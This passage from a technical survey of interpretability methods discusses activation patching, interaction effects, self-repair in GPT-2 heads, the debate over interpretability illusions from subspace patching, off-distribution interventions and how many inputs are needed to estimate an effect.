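Mean ablation has a similar problem. If the dataset average is 2.2, this prompt receives a dose of 0.2, which is close to neutral. But a true statement with an activation of 2.1, whose false partner has an activation of 1.9, receives a dose of 2, so ablation doubles the signal it was meant to remove.

### An OR gate and an AND gate

Corrupting a component and restoring it can give opposite answers about whether it affects the output, even with the same pair of inputs. Consider an OR gate, $y = \max(a, b)$, with clean values $a = b = 1$ and corrupted values $a = b = 0$. Corrupting $a$ or $b$ alone leaves $y$ at 1, but corrupting both lowers it to 0, and restoring either one then returns it to 1. With an AND gate, $y = \min(a, b)$, corrupting either one alone lowers $y$ to 0, and restoring only one after corrupting both leaves $y$ at 0.

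| Experiment | Change in $y$, OR gate | Change in $y$, AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt $a$ alone | 0 | -1 |
| Corrupt $b$ alone | 0 | -1 |
| Corrupt both | -1 | -1 |
| Restore $a$ alone | +1 | 0 |
| Restore $b$ alone | +1 | 0 |
| Restore both | +1 | +1 |

The interaction effect is the joint change minus the sum of the single changes. When we corrupt the OR gate's inputs, it is $-1 - (0 + 0) = -1$, so the whole effect is interaction. When we restore them, the single effects sum to 2 against a total of 1, and the interaction is again -1. For the AND gate it is +1 in both directions. In general it equals

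$$y(1,1) - y(1,0) - y(0,1) + y(0,0),$$

which is zero for a sum such as $y = a + b$. Corrupting and restoring a component of a sum therefore give the same number.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) concludes that corrupting finds both inputs of an AND gate in one pass, while restoring finds both inputs of an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to circuits built from AND gates, OR gates and adders. Most methods for finding circuits rely on corruption, so they can miss parts of OR gates.

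A corruption experiment also cannot distinguish an AND gate from a chain in which $a$ determines $b$ and $b$ determines $y$. In both, corrupting $a$, $b$, or both lowers $y$ by 1. A restoration experiment can distinguish them, because restoring either value alone restores the output of the chain but not that of the AND gate.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Corrupting a component while the rest of the network has the clean input tests whether the component's clean value was necessary. Restoring its clean value while the rest has the corrupted input tests whether that value was sufficient.

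| Result | Statement it supports | Statement it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting $M$ lowers the output | $M$'s clean value was necessary for the full clean output in this setting | $M$'s clean value is enough to produce the output |
| Corrupting $M$ changes nothing | $M$'s clean value was not necessary in this setting | $M$ has no causal role |
| Restoring $M$ recovers the output | $M$'s clean value was sufficient in this setting | The output cannot occur without it |
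| Restoring $M$ changes nothing | $M$'s clean value was not sufficient by itself | The clean run did not need it |

A set of heads that is sufficient in this sense may still depend on the rest of the model. The corrupted run still supplies everything the two inputs have in common, such as the grammar of the sentence, and the later layers still work. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that recovery after patching a set of heads is an effect within the full model. It does not prove that those heads could perform the task as a separate subnetwork. Testing that requires ablating everything outside the set.

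The difference can be large. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports five cases from a pretrained model in which the researcher found a circuit by restoration and then set it to zero on the clean input. The two effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852. This comparison changed both the direction of the experiment and the replacement value, so it does not show how much each contributed.

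### Interaction effects in GPT-2

In a transformer, every attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. When a researcher patches any one component, the rest of the stream still carries information about the input to later layers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this the component's bypass. The bypass stays clean when the researcher corrupts the component in a clean run, and stays corrupted when they restore the component in a corrupted run. Later layers combine the component's output with its bypass nonlinearly, so the component's effect can depend on whether the bypass is clean or corrupted.

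The paper calls the corruption effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the restoration effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). Its first result is that

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT},$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x').$$

The proof consists of adding the terms and cancelling. For input $a$ of the OR gate, the PIE is 1, the INT is -1 and the NIE is 0. The total effect of changing the input similarly splits into the PIE, the INT and a pure direct effect, which is the effect of changing the input while $M$ keeps its corrupted value.

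Whether the NIE "contains" an interaction is partly a matter of naming. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what this paper, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, calls the pure indirect effect (PIE). One could equally say that the PIE is the NIE minus the interaction. Each describes the component's effect with the rest of the network in a different state, so neither is its true effect. The interaction is a joint property of the component and the rest of the network.

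The paper's second result gives conditions under which the interaction is negligible. Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the component and its bypass between the two inputs. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream,

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how sharply the output curves. The size of the interaction is at most the length of $\delta_M$ times the length of $\delta_B$ times the greatest curvature in that region. It is zero if either change is zero, or if the effects of the two changes simply add, as they do when the later layers are linear over the region.

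The interaction is therefore small when the clean and corrupted inputs are similar. For $y = ab$ with clean values $a = b = 1$, lowering both values to 0 gives a corruption effect of 1 for $a$ and an interaction of 1. Lowering both to 0.9 gives a corruption effect of 0.1 but an interaction of only 0.01.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and measured the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when the order is the same. When the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was 0.15.

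In 99 of 129 tested transformers compiled from known programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input pair. A patching method that succeeds on such models may therefore fail on trained ones.

The table shows the effects for some heads in the indirect-object circuit, averaged over 1,000 pairs of sentences in which the corrupted version uses unrelated names. The first number in a head's label is its layer.

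| Head | Role that Wang and colleagues gave it | Restoration effect (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Corruption effect (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover: copies the remaining name to the output | 2.58 | -2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | -1.56 | -0.47 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | -0.37 | 0.11 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition: turns the name movers away from the repeated name | -0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
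| 5.5 | Induction: helps to detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover: lowers the correct name's score | -1.61 | 0.37 | -1.25 |

Heads 9.9 and 9.6 have the two largest restoration effects, but they rank 12th and 142nd out of 144 by corruption effect. Four backup heads that rank between 4th and 12th by restoration effect rank between 15th and 128th by corruption effect.

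A ranking by restoration has the opposite problem. Head 8.6 has the largest corruption effect, but restoring it alone achieves nothing. The corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John, so the name movers have nothing useful to copy, wherever head 8.6 directs them. The corruption ranking places all nine heads that help find the repeated name and pass on its position in the top 26 (the size of the circuit), but the restoration ranking places only one of them there, head 5.5.

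Researchers could reduce the interaction by choosing more similar inputs, but this would change what the experiment measures. A corrupted sentence that only swaps the two names still repeats a name, and all four induction heads then drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranked second with unrelated names. The average effects also hide large differences between sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the restoration effect was larger than its average.

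By the paper's theorem for sets, the joint corruption effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For 26 heads, there are about 67 million such terms. One joint experiment measures the sum of these interaction terms, which can't be calculated from the single effects alone.

For example, ablating the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads account for this gap. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, which means they shift the output towards the correct name in the first case and towards the wrong name in the second.

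### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers noticed compensation before they had this decomposition. In 2022, Wang and colleagues gave the name "backup name movers" to eight of the heads that take over when name movers are disabled. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported that when they ablated a whole attention layer in a factual recall task, another compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lowered the score of the most likely word.

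In Chinchilla 7B, the model McGrath and colleagues studied, the compensation typically restored about 70% of the original output. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the redundancy.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) later measured how much the backup heads contribute. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze the backup heads at their original outputs so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

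The label "backup" nevertheless covers heads that behave differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads most similar to name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so their negative interactions must involve other parts of the network. But ablating the name movers raised head 10.2's corruption effect from 0.05 to 0.31 and changed head 11.2 from hurting the task (-0.36) to helping it (0.24). A head's interaction score does not show which components it interacts with.

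Researchers also disagree about whether these components switch on in response to damage. Suppose one component writes $c = 2$, a second always writes $r = -c/2$, and the output is $c + r = 1$. Setting $c$ to zero lowers the output by only 1, although $c$ contributed 2 directly, because the second component rises from -1 to 0. The second component follows the same rule throughout, though its rise can look like a repair. A component that wrote -1 until $c$ fell below some threshold and then jumped to 0 would give the same result in this ablation. Setting $c$ to values between 0 and 2 would distinguish the two.

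Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect. The researchers changed those neurons' signal by a dose $\lambda$ and measured each later component's contribution to the judgement. They fitted a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

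in which a negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the effects at two intermediate doses fairly well.

They conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was already present. This is plausible for the components they tested, but they chose those components because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, and they studied only one main task. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

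*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports several mechanisms that contribute to self-repair and considers a single explanation unlikely. Evidence from another model also suggests a mixture. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten information-retrieving heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M. The heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, while other heads increased their contribution. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to these backup heads did not reproduce the increase. Whether self-repair has one mechanism or several, ablating one component understates its direct contribution.

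### Overdetermined causes

Mueller argues that such cases show a general weakness of counterfactual tests. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if one is removed, and the test implies that neither rock caused the break. This is called overdetermination, and the OR gate has the same structure. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classifies the backup heads as a case of it.

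The usual reply is that networks are continuous, so two components with similar effects will normally each add something, and a sufficiently precise measurement should find both. Mueller accepts that this is often true, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, so they discard those with small effects. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the circuits researchers find will systematically omit the more redundant kinds.

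Components can partly overlap in function. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Each MLP therefore has a larger effect when the other is ablated, although ablating either one alone still has a measurable effect.

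Joint interventions can recover causes that single ones miss. Corrupting both inputs of an OR gate reveals its dependence on the pair, which is why Mueller recommends searching over sets of components. He also recommends combining ablation with injecting high activations into inactive components. Testing each input in both directions is enough for a single OR or AND gate, but not if $y$ is 1 exactly when at least two of three inputs are 1. Corrupting one input then leaves the two that $y$ needs, and restoring one supplies too few, so $y$ changes only when at least two inputs are changed together.

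Preemption is easier to handle when researchers already know the primary components. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score based on these quantities can distinguish them, however many inputs researchers test. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once with the primary components present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the size of the effect grows. This growth includes every interaction between the candidate and the primary components, so researchers don't have to measure each one separately.

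The method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time when it removed the name movers, compared with 67% for the best method that left them in place. Removing other sets of three heads instead did similar damage but lowered the method's rate to 40%. The ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, which also covered other mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

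The method also needs a primary set to start from. When two causes act at the same time and neither has a visible effect, researchers don't know which set to remove, and the number of possible sets doubles with each added component.

### The claim that one patch supports

In the corruption experiment, replacing head 9.9's output on each of these 1,000 sentences with its output on the matched sentence with unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 0.29 on average. The rest of the network started from the clean input, and its activations could change in response to the replacement. This result does not establish 0.29 as the head's contribution to the task, because restoring the same head in the corrupted sentences raised the logit difference by 2.58.

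## What if an intervention creates states the network never enters?

When a researcher replaces head 9.9's output with its output on another sentence, the new value is one the head produces on some input. But the rest of the network still has the original sentence's activations, and perhaps no sentence produces that combination. Researchers intervene partly to create such states, because activations that always match can't be separated any other way. The experiment establishes that the edit changes the network's output, but it may not establish that the network normally produces its output this way, because the edited state can trigger computations that never happen in an ordinary run.

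### A patch through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a small network. It turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $h = (x, 0, x)$ and computes $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. Although $h_2$ is connected to the output, it is zero on every input, so the output equals $x$ and the value reaches it through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds $x$ but has no connection to the output.

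Researchers can patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. They choose a vector $v$ of length 1 and replace only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big[v \cdot (h' - h)\big]\,v,$$

where $h$ comes from the run they are editing and $h'$ from the source run. Suppose the source input is 3, the edited input is 1, and $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $h' = (3, 0, 3)$ and $h = (1, 0, 1)$. The two states differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(1, 1, 0)$ and gives $(2, 1, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, exactly as if the researcher had changed $x$ from 1 to 3.

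But $h_3$ is still 1. The output rose because $h_2$ went from 0 to 1, which no input can cause. The direction works by combining two unrelated properties: $h_1$ differs between the inputs, and $h_2$ can affect the output. Patching $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, direct the name movers by signalling whether the repeated name came first or second. This signal can bypass the layer-8 MLP, which seemed to contribute little to the task.

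Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that carries the signal. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping activations along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They trained it on some names, objects and sentence templates and tested it on others. Each test swapped activations between two sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should make the model output the repeated name.

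The table measures success in two ways. The first is the average fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means the model came, on average, to prefer the wrong name. The second is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. The researchers also split each direction into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that has no effect on it.

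| What the researchers swapped | MLP in layer 8: fall in logit difference | MLP in layer 8: IIA | Residual stream after layer 8: fall in logit difference | Residual stream after layer 8: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | -8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
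| The part of it that they ignore | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, swapping one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but swapping the entire activation slightly increased it. Removing the direction's ignored part, which has no effect by itself, also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The small network showed the same pattern. In the residual stream, the direction, its readable part and the whole activation all had large effects. That direction also closely matched the one the name movers' attention is most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78, where 1 means the same direction).

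A further experiment suggests that the MLP direction is little evidence of what the MLP had learned. Makelov and colleagues created an MLP with random weights, used DAS to find a direction in its activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching along the original direction. They argue that any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream will probably contain such a direction, because the information reaches the MLP's activations and the MLP's output can affect later components.

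Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for factual recall in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. Earlier researchers had noticed that ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights, works even in layers that do not appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 a patch along a single direction closely imitates the ROME edit, and that this patch fails without its ignored part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

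In the small network, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output by 2 and patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 2. These results could also mean that both directions carry $x$ and that their effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot exclude this for the MLP, but consider it unlikely because it would require almost exact cancellation in every MLP along the route, including random ones. This plausibility argument is reasonable, although components of GPT-2 do partly oppose one another.

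### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and call these effects discoveries about distributed representations. They mainly object to splitting a direction into a part the next layer reads and a part it ignores. Activations change from input to input, and these changes need not be confined to what the next layer reads. Even a direction that the network uses will therefore usually have an ignored part.

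They test this on $h_3$, which both sides accept as the true route in the small network. Its readable part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector from $x = 3$ into $x = 1$ gives an output of 1.4 instead of 3. Only 20% of the intended change remains, so the test would reject the correct answer.

This result depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that this rescaling would strengthen their objection, but a direct calculation gives the opposite result. The rescaled patch produces the state $(1, 0.8, 1.4)$ and an output of 3, which is the full effect. Even so, neither version of the test can distinguish $h_3$ from the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ in this network. The single output reads only one direction, so after rescaling both have the same readable part and both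 pass. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than $h_3$ does. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights read 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find any relevant structure, given that the model gets about 92% of the sentences right. They point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when nothing important has changed. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the logit difference falls by half. This is a fair warning, but the logit difference in these tests started at about 3.3, so removing 46.7% of it cuts the odds in favour of the correct name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a substantial change for one direction in one layer.

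Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to make the model return the source prompt's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts. The name-order experiment is better evidence because it tested on names and templates not seen in training.

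The reply shows that these edits change the output and that the network's response to them is a fact about the network, but it does not show that the network uses the same route in ordinary runs. In the small network, $h_2$ is zero on every input, and in GPT-2 swapping the MLP's whole activation did not move the answer towards the other name. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' own DAS runs gave an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The two groups agree about the MLP, since an IIA of 4% would lead Wu and colleagues to reject it as the place where the model represents name order.

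### How far interventions move activations

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how often common intervention methods take activations outside their natural range. They compared edited activations with the natural activations each edit was meant to imitate, using the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), which is the smallest average movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. Their baseline was the same distance between two sets of natural activations.

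Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions, another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the third, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to swap. In all three cases, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than the baseline was. They add that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

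Such shifts are common for a geometric reason. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Taking the first neuron's value from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second's from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from zero and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that a convex region contains every such mixture of its points only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the values available to some neuron depend on the values of the others, patching enough neurons from enough inputs will therefore create an unnatural state.

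### Harmless and harmful shifts

Some shifts cannot affect the output. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the result unchanged. Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation $\psi$ and any set of states $X$. They define the behavioural null-space as

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X\,\}.$$

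For example, suppose one variable is always 5 when a second variable is high and 2 when the second is low, and later layers use only the first variable's sign. Setting the first variable to 2 while the second is high creates a state that never occurs, but the output does not change. This shift does not undermine claims about what $\psi$ computes as a whole, but it could mislead a researcher studying the steps within $\psi$, because those steps may respond to the change even if their effects later disappear.

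Harmful shifts activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive in natural states but affect behaviour after the edit. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs and three hidden units. It assigns a state to class A if the hidden units sum to a positive number, and to class B otherwise. The natural class A states are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and the natural class B states are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The mean of the class A states minus the mean of the class B states is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

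Adding this difference to the first class B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The total rises from 0 to 0.5 and the network now answers A, as a researcher would hope. But the whole increase comes from the third hidden unit, which computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$ and is zero for all four natural states.

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. In this example, that mixture is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where the total is zero and the effect disappears. They take this as confirmation that the hidden unit caused the effect. That is already clear from the third unit's value, and the network never enters the mixture state either, so the effect's disappearance there would not be conclusive on its own.

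A hidden pathway can also cause "dormant behavioural changes", which appear only in some contexts. One example adds a third class, C, and a context value that raises C's score. When the context value is 0, the edited state still gives A. When it is 1, the edited state gives C, although every natural state would still give A or B. A researcher who tested only the first context would miss the change, and nobody can test every context.

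### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the shifts by adding a penalty, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, to the training of the alignment. For each swap, they take natural activations that already have the combination of variable values that the swap should produce, and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. The loss penalises the edited activation $\hat{h}$ for differing from the target in position or direction:

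$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL}).$$

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss reduced the EMD without lowering the IIA. A modified version of the loss compares only the parts of $\hat{h}$ and $h_{CL}$ that the alignment assigns to each causal variable, and sums the losses over the variables. This version can replace the usual training objective, which rewards only correct outputs.

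One test of the modified loss used artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. Training on outputs gave an earth mover's distance (EMD) of 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions and an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.997. Training on the modified loss gave 0.007 and 0.9988. Training on outputs therefore produced an almost perfect IIA even though it moved activations more than four times as far from the natural ones as training on the modified loss did.

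The modified loss also did better when the researchers trained an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on a group with different spacing. Across 30 trained alignments, accuracy on the new group was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in EMD, and EMD accounted for 73% of the variation. These alignments came from three training methods, so other differences between the methods may explain some of this relationship. The result also comes from a small artificial task in which the researchers knew the true variables. They stress that a smaller shift lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

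### Checks for natural states

The most direct check compares the size of the shift with natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3's stated confidence in its answers, comparing edited activations with natural ones from 3,000 trials. The edits multiplied the activations' length by 0.91 to 1.10, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Cosine similarity to the unedited activations was above 0.99, which the paper also calls natural, although the natural range began at 0.997. Edits at the next token position caused similar shifts but affected the stated confidence very differently. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have produced the result, but the first position could still have a hidden pathway that the second lacks.

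Choosing the patch that stays closest to the network's natural states can also lead to the wrong explanation. In the small network of Makelov and colleagues, the natural states lie on the line $(x, 0, x)$. The misleading patch produces $(2, 1, 1)$, which is 1.22 from that line, while patching the true route, $h_3$, produces $(1, 0, 3)$, which is 1.41 from it.

Swapping in a component's whole activation from a real input puts the component in a state it can really enter. This check exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2. But that state may still never occur alongside the rest of the network's state, and swapping only part of a component offers less protection. Grant and colleagues give an example with the output $y = h_1 - h_2 + (h_3 + h_4)/2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every input, so they cancel. Copying $h_2$ from $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ into $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ changes the output from 1 to -1.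 This matches the source state's output, even though $h_2$ normally plays no part in producing it.

Splitting a direction into a part that later components read and a part they don't requires knowing which of those components matter. An MLP's hidden activations affect the output only through one weight matrix, so that matrix determines the split. In the residual stream after layer 8, every direction affects some later component, so Makelov and colleagues used only the weights with which the three name movers read it. Choosing different components would give a different split. Even if the part that is read keeps its full effect, it may be a direction that rarely varies in ordinary runs, or one whose effect another direction normally cancels.

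Grant and colleagues combine distance and splitting in one procedure. It fits a flat surface through the nearest natural activations of the intended class and measures the part of the edited activation that lies off this surface. It then adds that part to many natural activations, and the shift counts as harmless if the output changes very little for all of them. The procedure can miss dormant changes in untested contexts. It also adds the shift only to natural activations, while an actual edit can combine the shift with other changes.

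Varying the size of the edit helps find where the network breaks down. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a reference curve in which the log-odds of a concept change in proportion to the steering strength, assuming that concepts correspond to nearly perpendicular directions and that the readout is linear. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering takes activations further from their natural region and gradually damages the model's abilities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends staying below the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. This helps with controlling a model, but hidden pathways can become active well before the output collapses.

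The path of an edit matters as well as its size. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) fitted a curve through a model's natural activations and found that steering along the curve kept the model's predictions much closer to the target than steering in a straight line. If an effect appears only when steering in a straight line, an unnatural state may be causing it.

The shape of the response is harder to interpret. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in separate basins and that later layers pull slightly altered activations back into them. It proposes that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another. If so, a small edit would do little and a larger one would change the output suddenly, even if the network ended up in a natural state. A smooth response can also come from an unnatural mechanism. In the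 small network, applying a fraction $t$ of the patch gives an output of $1 + 2t$ whether the patch goes through $h_3$ or through the normally silent $h_2$.

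## How many inputs are needed to estimate an effect?

Researchers test even a well-chosen edit on only some of the inputs their claim covers. For example, the claim that a set of heads restores 90% of GPT-2 small's performance on indirect object identification covers all sentences of that kind, but researchers may have tested only a few thousand. The likely gap between the average over the tested sentences and the average over all such sentences depends mainly on how many were tested and how much the results vary, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the size of the network.

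The quantity to estimate is again $\theta$, the average score over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared intervention distribution (the rule for choosing interventions). Asiaee keeps the score between 0 and 1 so that simple guarantees apply. For a simplified model of the network, the score is 1 if the model and the network give different outputs after matching interventions and 0 if they agree, so the model's fidelity is $1 - \theta$. For a set of components, the score is the normalised recovery from activation patching.

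### The number of runs

For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1 with average $\hat\theta_n$, Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$P\big(|\hat\theta_n - \theta| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the error rate we will accept, $\delta$, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the effect to within 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore takes $\ln(40)/0.005$, or 738 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs, and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445.

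These figures allow for the most variable scores possible, half of them 0 and half 1. If the scores vary less, the usual interval based on the normal distribution is narrower, but it is approximate and can be inaccurate in small samples.

A researcher who computes a 95% confidence interval for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small should expect about seven intervals to miss the true effect, if each misses 5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With $\delta = 0.05/144$, each head needs 1,732 runs, or about 249,000 in total. The researcher can use the same prompts for every head, because the correction does not require the tests to be independent. Testing a hundred times as many components would raise the requirement only to 2,653 runs each. The researcher can also choose a head on one set of prompts and measure its effect on a fresh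 set, in which case the measurement needs only 738 runs.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range, which raw logit differences don't have. If changes in the logit difference were known to always lie between -10 and 10, estimating their average to within 0.1 would take 73,778 runs. Asiaee instead clips the recovery score, counting negative values as 0 and values above 1 as 1.

Clipping each prompt's recovery to between 0 and 100% changes the quantity being estimated. If a patch recovers 140% of the logit difference on one prompt and 40% on another, the average is 90% without clipping and 70% with it. If the recoveries are -50% and 50%, clipping raises the average from 0 to 25%. Asiaee argues that clipping is often acceptable because extreme values may come from unnatural states. They may, but they may also be real effects, and Asiaee does not measure how much clipping changes the results.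 Reporting both the clipped and unclipped averages would show whether clipping matters.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent runs. Suppose a researcher writes 74 prompts and expands them to 740 by paraphrasing each one. If the paraphrases of a prompt always give the same score, the experiment contains only 74 independent results, and the margin is 0.16 instead of 0.05. If the scores are only similar, the margin is between these two values.

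The usual remedy is to treat each group of related prompts as one unit. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. If the standard error triples, the data contain about a ninth of the information they seemed to.

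Whether two prompts count as independent also depends on the population the claim covers. If a researcher draws one of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates at random for each sentence and makes a claim only about sentences from those templates, 738 sentences are 738 independent draws. For a claim about English sentences of this kind in general, the templates are themselves a sample of 15, which gives a margin of 0.35 if their results are independent. Adding new names and places does not enlarge that sample.

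### Checking the results before the end

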